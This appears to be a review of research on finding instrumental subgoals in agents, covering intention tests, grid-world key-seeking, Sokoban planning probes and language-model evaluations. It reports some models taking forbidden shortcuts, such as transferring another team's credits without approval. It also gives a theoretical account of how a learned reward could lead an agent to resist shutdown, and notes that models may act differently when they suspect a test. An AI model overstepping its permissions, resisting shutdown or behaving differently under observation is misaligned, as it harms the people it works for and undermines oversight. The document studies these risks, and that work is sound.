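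The fall is better supported than the peak. At the peak, step 200, the two judges agreed on 55.3% of answers, barely more than chance. GPT-4o flagged 46% of those answers, so a second judge marking them at random would have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on how many it flagged. The judges agreed on 88.2% of the final model's answers, but two judges who each flagged 12% at random would agree on 79%. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates and would like people to check a sample of the answers.

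The limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per answer is another possible problem. A model that learned to reason at greater length might reach the limit before stating a plan, which could lower the later scores without any change in what the model would do.

Even a reliable score would measure only what the model writes. Alparslan and colleagues say that a flagged answer doesn't show that the model has a matching internal goal or would behave the same way elsewhere. Some tasks also prompt the behaviour they test for. One has the model describe how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes such steps might only be following the instruction.

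Still, a list has some clear advantages over discovery. It doesn't need a map of states, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers can use the same list to test different models, or one model at different times. It can also cover conditions such as staying switched on, which a detector of visited states misses. But it can't find an aim that nobody thought to include. A list that included "acquiring resources" might have helped someone find the agents that hoarded keys in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. No list of convergent drives would have included heading for the right-hand end of the level, because that is useful for hardly any goal outside that game.

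An evaluator could also use the list to decide what to record. Each state could include the agent's position, whether it is still running, how many keys it holds and whether anyone can still interrupt it. Comparing these quantities with those of a reference policy would reveal an agent that holds three spare keys or keeps its off switch out of reach, even if it visits the same cells as every other agent.

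## Testing whether a state is a means, a side effect or an end

A detector gives the evaluator a list of candidate states, and a comparison with a reference policy shortens the list. To find out whether the agent pursues any of the remaining states as a means, the evaluator has to change the environment and see what the agent does differently.

### What counts as intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a change of this kind to define intention. An agent intended an outcome that its action caused if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome.

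In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure of getting the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The definition also covers the steps of a plan. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If someone guaranteed that the robot would have beans, it could skip that step and do just as well, so it intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to stay switched on.

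Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the agent's total utility. The outcome must also be necessary for the inequality to hold, which keeps side effects out.

On the 19-cell floor with a locked door, the planner fetches the key and reaches the goal in ten moves, for a return of 0.387. Walking straight to the door would normally earn nothing. If the planner were guaranteed the key, that route would reach the goal in eight moves for a return of 0.478, more than the 0.387 it gets now, so the planner intends to get the key. When the door is open, an agent that walks along the top wall gets 0.478, the same as it would get by walking through the middle of the room. The middle route does as well even without a guarantee that the agent visits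 the corner, so the agent doesn't intend to visit it.

Some outcomes matter only in combination. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if only one of these applied. The donor would still prefer to give if one of the benefits were guaranteed either way, but not if all three were. An evaluator who tests candidates one at a time could miss such cases, and ten candidates have 1,023 possible combinations to test.

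A forced state can also be intended. Every route to the goal crosses the doorway, so the agent visits it no more often than a competent reference policy does. But the agent could have stayed in the first room, and it crosses the doorway because the goal is on the other side. To test whether the doorway is a means or an end, an evaluator can start the agent in the second room. An agent that uses the doorway as a means will head for the goal, while one that values standing in doorways may go back.

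The definition separates side effects from intended outcomes, but a further test is needed to separate means from ends. The coffee robot intends to get the beans, and it also intends to get the coffee, because it would no longer do the work if the coffee were guaranteed.

### From beliefs to behaviour

The inequality depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an evaluator usually can't observe. But they can at least rule out some candidates with a diagram of causes and effects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the agent's decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to the agent's utility. In Bob's case, no path leads from Alice's car to anything he cares about.

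The same two paths identify an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has if the best policies would benefit from controlling the outcome. Intention concerns why the agent chose the policy it actually follows, so an agent can have an incentive to control something without intending to control it.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. The evaluator changes the environment so that the outcome happens whatever the agent does. If the agent then changes its policy, it counts as having intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it finds the best policy after every possible change to the environment, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when its policy brings strictly more utility.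 Few trained agents meet these conditions exactly. The behavioural version is also very broad. Even a thermostat would count as intending to warm a room, because it turns off the heating when someone else warms the room.

The test was applied to two CoinRun agents. The one that ignored coins kept heading for the end of the level even with the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. The other, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin nearby, so it intended to get the coin.

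Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by telling it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopping when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continuing when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then towards "banana". It therefore treated "monkey" as a means, although the prompt had already described the plan.

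One test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped when the user already had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed something besides the user's knowledge, which was the only thing it was meant to change.

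These demonstrations used individual conversations, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A more careful test would repeat each version many times and include a control that adds similar wording without granting the outcome.

### A protocol for a flagged state

An evaluator can turn the definition into a series of tests. The first step is to record the agent's normal behaviour over many runs, then change one thing at a time:

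- **Grant the outcome.** Start the agent with the key already in hand.
- **Make it useless.** Leave the key where it is and unlock the door.
- **Offer another route.** Keep the door locked and open a second doorway that needs no key.

In each case, the evaluator records whether the agent still goes to the candidate state, how far out of its way it goes and whether it still reaches the goal.

| Change | If the state is a means | If it is a side effect | If it is an end |
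|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the outcome | agent skips the state | no change | agent skips the state, unless it can get more of the same |
| Make it useless | agent skips the state | no change | agent still goes there |
| Offer a shorter route that avoids it | agent takes the new route | agent takes the new route | agent still goes there if the detour is worth it |
| Move it off the usual route | agent follows it while it is useful | agent leaves it behind | agent follows it |

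Unlocking the door distinguishes the planner from the key-seeker, as in the first section, but starting each agent with the only key does not, because both then skip the detour. An agent whose usual route happens to cross the key's cell still crosses it whether the door is unlocked or the key is granted.

Moving the key helps to identify memorised routes. Langosco and colleagues suggest a more formal check, which compares two explanations of a run, one in which the agent was heading for some cell and one in which it was following a fixed rule. In a small grid, they took a policy that had memorised one route and moved its starting point, and the policy got stuck. They calculated a 7% probability that this policy was pursuing a goal, compared with over 99.9% for policies that headed capably for the right cell or the wrong one. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger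 environments.

The evaluator can also estimate how much the agent values the key by changing the length of the detour. Suppose the door is open and the key is at the end of a corridor leading away from the starting cell. To get the key, the agent has to walk to the end and back before setting off for the goal. As before, the key-seeker acts as though it gets a separate reward w for the key, on a scale where the goal is worth 1.

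| Length of corridor | Extra moves | Agent fetches the key if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 2 | 0.09 |
| 2 cells | 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 cells | 6 | 0.28 |
| 4 cells | 8 | 0.37 |

If an agent fetches the key from two cells away but not from three, w is between 0.18 and 0.28. This assumes that the agent accurately weighs the extra steps against the rewards, so the range is only a rough estimate for a real agent.

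An agent may also fetch the key because it mistakenly believes it needs the key to pass through an open door. To rule this out, the evaluator can put the goal in the top-right corner of the first room, where no door is in the way. But fetching the key then adds four moves to a two-move journey, so the test would detect only agents with w above 0.34.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that an agent pursuing something as a means has reason to protect whatever else its end requires. Someone who needs cocoa powder to bake a cake won't smash the eggs on the way to the shop, because the cake needs eggs too. If they wanted only the cocoa, the eggs wouldn't matter. An evaluator could apply this by making the nearest key seal the doorway when picked up and placing a safe key further away. A planner that wanted the key only to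 reach the goal would take the safe key, while an agent that wanted only a key would take the nearest one. The test is less useful for an agent that wants both the key and the goal, since it also has a reason to keep the doorway open.

### A useless key in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 30.

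In the first map, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

A third map had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on an identical map without the key.

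| Map | Runs with key pickup | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key useless, no door | 17.0% | 98.9% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Two paths, no key | – | 75.5% |

With the door gone, the model still went out of its way to pick up the key 17% of the time. This suggests that the model treats the key mostly as a means, but also has a weak tendency to seek it for its own sake. If the key were purely a means, the model would have had no reason to make the detour, and if it were a strong end, the model would have picked it up far more often.

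On the two-path map, collecting the key takes no extra moves, so even a slight preference for it should show. A model with no preference would take each path about half the time, and this model took the path with the key about 17 percentage points more often than that. With around 100 runs, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. But the model may favour that path even when there is no key, so the best baseline would be how often it took the same path on the matching map without a key.

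The evidence that the key made the model less successful is weaker. The success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4%, or about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves rose slightly, from 74.3% to 76.0%. The 75% figure also needs a baseline, because roughly half of all moves in an open grid would take the model closer to the key anyway.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt is another possible explanation, because even on maps with no door, it described at length how keys unlock doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key first. Replacing the key with an unexplained symbol, or leaving out the instructions about doors, would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

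A detector that counts visits would flag the key on the two-path map, because the model visits it in two thirds of the runs. The model is drawn to the key, but the key opens nothing, so reporting it as a step towards the goal would be wrong.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

The same comparison works on tasks that have no map. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten language models seven workplace tasks to carry out on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official procedure was to scale down services and request an extension, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

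The researchers varied the conditions and ran 210 trials of each version:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Trials in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and useful | open | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | open | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden but useful | open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden but useful | blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it served no purpose, and took it much more often when it was the only way to finish, as we would expect if the shortcut is a means. The records of individual trials also fit this explanation, because the model had tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases where the record showed a shortcut taken for the task.

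These totals combine models that behaved very differently. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases across all versions of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. When the official procedure for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An average over ten models can show that usefulness matters, but evaluators have to test a particular model to learn how it behaves.

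### Means that outlive their usefulness

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents that respond differently when a means becomes useless. In the paper's grid world, agents earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught them. Shields gave no reward but protected the agent, and a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield.

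One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, when there were nearly always monsters around. In longer runs, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Another agent trained on runs of 100 steps, so it had experienced a world without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Shields were therefore a means for the second agent, but had become partly an end for the first.

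Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They showed it ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user about. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Asking had been useful in every example, and the model still asked when there was nothing to find out.

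An earlier case comes from the 2021 Keys and Chests experiments, in which agents kept gathering keys even when there were too few chests to use them on. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value keys partly because keys led to reward in training and gave more frequent feedback than chests did.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent this with a training method based on regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return the agent actually gets. On the 19-cell floor with a locked door, the key-seeker has no regret, because fetching the key is the best policy. With the door open, its detour to the key delays it and results in a regret of 0.091. In minimax-regret training, a second program searches for environments where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. For the key-seeker, that program would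 choose floors with open doors.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's highest regret to within some small amount of the minimum, the agent's return on any mix of environments in the set will be within that same amount of the best possible. An agent that lost significant return by pursuing a useless means would fail this standard.

The results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. When it knew the best possible return, the most advanced version of the method prevented the problem even if only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished keys from chests. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past scores, the same version did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Agents seldom scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done.

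Searching for situations with high regret could also help an evaluator find tests that nobody had thought of. But calculating regret requires knowing the intended goal, and the search would miss a mistaken aim that doesn't reduce the agent's performance on that goal.

### A small reward for a means can take over

A means can also become an end because the reward function treats it as one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. If she eats them only for her health and the assistant treats them as an end, it will keep serving vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

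To show how much damage a small error of this kind can do, they describe an environment with three states:

1. The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
2. The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The terminal state has a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state.

The best policy is to always move, because the occasional large reward more than makes up for the loss from passing through the instrumental state. The average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.97 when ε is 0.01 and M is 100.

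Suppose someone mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal state. Under the mistaken reward, an agent that keeps moving would average 0.99 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximizes the mistaken reward will stay there forever. Under the true reward, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

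Marklund and colleagues describe this mistake as conflating reward with value. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from scaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and V is the value function. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, however small, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example above, a β of just over 0.02 is enough.

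This can happen when researchers learn a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and researchers fit the reward function by assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state and people judge them by long-term prospects, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

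On the 19-cell floor, this would turn the value table from the first section into a reward table, with a reward of 0.73 at the doorway. An agent that earned these rewards on every step would have no reason to enter the goal, because that would end the run. It could stop beside the goal and keep walking into the wall, earning 1.00 each time.

Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained in 2018 on a learned reward function, that climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. It kept receiving reward for as long as it stayed, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. They also suggest that an agent could resist shutdown for this reason. If its designers wanted it to shut down, and the learned reward function favoured steps towards shutdown, the agent might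 do best by repeating those steps without ever finishing.

The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases. They say the problem is likely when the agent can't often return to the states with the highest reward and can easily stay in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads. In such an environment, an evaluator should check how long the agent stays in a candidate state, because an agent that uses a state as a means will move on when it can.

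### Why one environment is not enough

When the door is locked, the planner and the key-seeker make the same ten moves, so they can't be told apart from recordings. A perfect agent that disliked keys would also make those moves as long as w is above −0.43, because fetching the key and reaching the goal would still be better than staying in the first room and earning nothing.

Opening the door narrows the range of possible values of w, and corridors of different lengths narrow it further. Langosco and colleagues link this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in every situation observed so far, yet lead to different behaviour in a new one.

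In principle, a well-chosen set of environments can solve this problem. Arghal and colleagues explain that, in earlier work, an observer who can design the environments was shown to be able to identify an agent's goal through experiments if the agent sees its whole environment, always maximizes its utility and adapts perfectly to anything new. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. An agent may also make a poor move because it is mistaken about where it is, and their analysis of GPT-OSS-20B's activations suggests that this explains many of the model's errors.

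*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an observer can predict, from behaviour alone, what an agent guided by a model of the world will do in a new environment. For example, an agent's behaviour at its first open door depends on its beliefs about doors as well as on how much it values keys.

Testing in several environments is also harder if the agent can recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, though they can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't express. If an agent leaves a useless key alone only because it thinks someone is watching, the test will wrongly classify the key as a means.

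## Looking for subgoals inside the network

An evaluator can't always change the environment to tell the planner, the key-seeker and the memorizer apart. But the three agents probably differ internally even when they make the same moves. A planner has to work out that its route goes through the key and the doorway, while a memorizer needs only its next move. Every successful run goes through the doorway, so going through it doesn't show that the agent has it as a subgoal. If an evaluator could find a plan to cross the doorway in the network while the agent was still in the corner, that would be evidence that it does.

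Evidence of a subgoal would be in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something specific from these numbers, such as whether the agent will pick up the key later in the run. In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations while the network is running and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

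Unavoidable states are also a problem for probes. On this floor, an agent still in the first room will cross the doorway on every successful run, so a probe could predict the crossing perfectly from the agent's position alone. The evaluator would have to train the probe on floors where only some runs cross the doorway, for example with goals in either room, and then apply it to the floor where the crossing is forced.

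### Sokoban and two guesses

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both tools to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move, with each update called a tick. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search algorithm, but after 250 million training steps it solved 97.3% of new levels.

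The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.01 on every step. Pushing a box to a square in the middle of the floor earns nothing, so if the agent plans such a push, that push is a good candidate for an instrumental subgoal.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network tracks, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a run only after it had finished.

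They trained linear probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe received the 32 numbers for one square from one layer. A baseline probe received only what the board showed at that square. Since the answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. They therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five answers, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

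| What the probe receives | Approach direction | Box-push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for that square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Nine squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations for those nine squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares doubled the baseline's score but improved the activation probes only slightly, so the network seems to store most of its information about a square at that square.

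The baseline is fairly weak. The starting board determines everything this agent will do, so a powerful enough program could predict every push from the board by working out the solution. The comparison shows that the network has already computed much of the solution, and that a very simple probe can read it from the network.

The same approach can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming actions, such as "left in three steps". Probes given a whole layer as input only slightly outperformed the baseline, so the researchers rejected the idea.

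### Watching a plan form and rewriting it

If the predictions come from a plan, they should improve as the network does more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 runs, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. Maps of the predicted pushes showed routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once.

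In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked its own way in. A few ticks later, the probes showed a longer route that worked. In other examples, the researchers added a wall across a planned route or removed a wall to open a better one, and the agent adapted its plan. An instrumental subgoal should change in this way when circumstances change. But these were selected examples in hand-made levels, so they don't show how often the agent adapts its plans.

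To find out whether the plan controls the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. For each answer a linear probe can give, it has learned a vector w, a direction in the activations that stands for that answer. The researchers added these vectors to the activations g at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. Each figure covers 200 levels and averages over five probes.

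| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, and some did so far more often than others. Without this control, the effect of the probe vectors would have looked larger than it is. The difference between probe and random vectors is still large, especially in the third layer.

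The agent still finished the level after these edits. They changed its route but not its goal, as we would expect if the squares on the route are means to that goal. The researchers also used edits to help the agent. In one set of 200 levels, it always pushed the first box onto the nearest target, which blocked the corridor to the last one. It solved none of these levels without extra thinking time. When the researchers wrote in a plan to enter the corridor or to push the first box aside, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise failed.

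### Readable is not the same as used

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) applies a harder test to probes of this kind. It defines a network as causally representing a plan if a simple model can predict the agent's later actions from the activations, and changing the activations changes those actions to match.

They trained their own DRC and used difficult levels from a standard collection. At each step, they edited the activations just enough to change the probe's prediction, then checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. The average covers all the edits. The best case counts a success if any of the alternative directions or choices worked.

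| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only the box-direction probe had a strong causal effect. The edits seemed to fail when the new move would have left the box stuck against a wall, which explains part of the gap between the probe's average and best case.

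Of the items probed, "which box comes next" sounds most like a subgoal, and the probe predicted it slightly better than it predicted the agent's direction. Yet changing this information inside the network rarely changed what the agent did. The network may not use it at all. If the network stores a route for every box, a probe could still predict the next box from those routes. An evaluator who stopped at the F1 score would have reported a subgoal that plays little part in the agent's decisions.

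Taufeeque and colleagues' figures for the agent's own direction differ from those of Bush and colleagues, whose edits redirected the agent more than 90% of the time, but the experiments also differed. Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route on every step, in levels that offered an easy alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in levels that mostly require pushing boxes. A causal score therefore depends on the situations and the size of the edit as well as on the concept. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

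### Walking in circles to gain time

The same researchers noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, usually in the first five steps of a level. This looks like a mistake, since every step reduces the agent's reward. A detector that counts visits might flag the squares on the loop, even though the squares themselves aren't useful to the agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent looped to gain time to compute. To test this, they forced it to take six thinking steps at the start, which removed about 75% of the early loops. When they replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This is the "grant the outcome" test from the previous section, and the result suggests that most of the loops are a means of getting thinking time.

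The probes suggest that the agent uses the time spent in loops to improve its plan. The F1 score of the box plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other runs. The two distributions overlap, so some of the loops may be accidental.

In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, Filan interviewed a co-author of the Sokoban studies and pointed out that time to think is a resource AI systems can gain. Gaining time to think is also a subgoal that no map of the board would show.

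### How the network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected each channel and found that 59 carry information about future routes. In a typical case, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will move right. Anyone who knows which channel this is can read the plan without a probe.

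The network starts its routes with short stretches beside the boxes and targets. At each tick, its weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, or a weaker value around a corner. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

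To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the earlier probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

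The agent usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks. The values in the route channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could wrongly conclude that it values finishing quickly, especially since its training reward penalised every step.

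Garriga-Alonso told Filan that he originally hoped to detect planning by finding scores for possible futures and a step that picks the highest. The route channels work a little like this, since the stronger route suppresses the weaker. But they score stretches of route on a board, and another network might not use a similar scheme. Garriga-Alonso also expects most trained networks to have several competing tendencies, such as a tendency to move right, alongside any single goal.

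### Finding subgoals without a list

In all the Sokoban work, people had to guess or recognise what the activations meant. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) automated more of this interpretation in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*.

The networks learned to predict the next action in recordings of other agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recorded agents visited coloured cells in a set order. In the grid version, the colours always came in the same four pairs, so each pair was a subgoal. The recordings contained no rewards and no mention of subgoals.

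Even so, the network learned to represent the subgoals. Linear probes identified the correct subgoal 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% of the time roughly halfway through a six-layer network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because an agent's first few moves are often consistent with several destinations. The probes' confidence in the correct subgoal increased as a run went on.

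Kobayashi and colleagues then replaced the probes with a second network, the metacontroller, which needs no labels. They froze the first network and let the metacontroller adjust its activations halfway through. The adjustment depends on a short code z, which the metacontroller updates at each step t:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a proposed new code, and βₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. A value of 0 keeps the old code, and a value of 1 replaces it with the new one.

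During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including what happens later. Its objective is to improve the prediction of each action while putting as little information as possible into the codes. An efficient solution is to encode where the agent is heading and keep that code until the agent arrives. Training favoured this solution even though no one supplied a list of destinations. The gate learned to be almost fully open or shut, and it opened when the agent moved on to its next subgoal.

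This worked only when the first network stayed frozen. If both networks trained together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again. Keeping the first network frozen suits diagnosis, because an evaluator wants to leave a finished agent unchanged.

To learn what the codes meant, the researchers ran a simulated four-legged robot with random codes and noted which codes were active when it reached each colour. They then reused those codes in new layouts. Switching to a "go to blue" code at step 30, even if the robot was already heading elsewhere, raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. In another test, they used a code to send the robot straight from one colour to another, a sequence that never occurred in training, and the success rate rose from 10% to 24%.

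So the codes do influence the robot's destination, but it still missed blue in nearly two thirds of the runs. The researchers controlled it much more reliably when they used the true labels to train a separate adjustment for each subgoal and applied the adjustments in the right order. Probes could read the subgoals from the middle of the network almost to the end, but the adjustments worked best near the middle, so the best layer for reading a subgoal may be a poor place to change it.

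An evaluator could train a metacontroller on recordings of a finished agent and treat each switch as a possible subgoal. But Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks out of distinct subgoals, and an ordinary agent's behaviour may not divide into clear subgoals. The method could also find codes for habits. For example, one code might stand for the memorizer's first two moves and have nothing to do with the key. Moving the key and reusing the code would help show whether the code stands for reaching the key or for a fixed sequence of moves.

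### Reading a language model's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collects a useless key. They also probed the model's activations, but only on grids with a single goal and no keys or doors, so the results can't explain why the model collects the key.

The researchers first tried to recover the model's internal map of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified 75.7% of cells correctly from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The recovered maps often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the recovered map. Some of that agreement must be chance, because more than one move often leads towards the goal.

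They next trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once.

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model has reasoned, its next move is easier to decode but its longer plan is harder to decode, so an evaluator looking for a distant subgoal might do better to look before the reasoning starts. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because many routes contain long straight stretches, and a decoder that had learned only this would easily beat it. A baseline that receives only the grid, as in the Sokoban work, would be more informative.

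The researchers tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, but this mostly failed. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions they had probed had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it gives its move.

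*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar gap. A readout from the last few tokens of reasoning predicted how firmly a model had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A length-based baseline reached 0.64, meaning that much of this information was available without looking inside the model. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a chosen action, the model switched to it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction.

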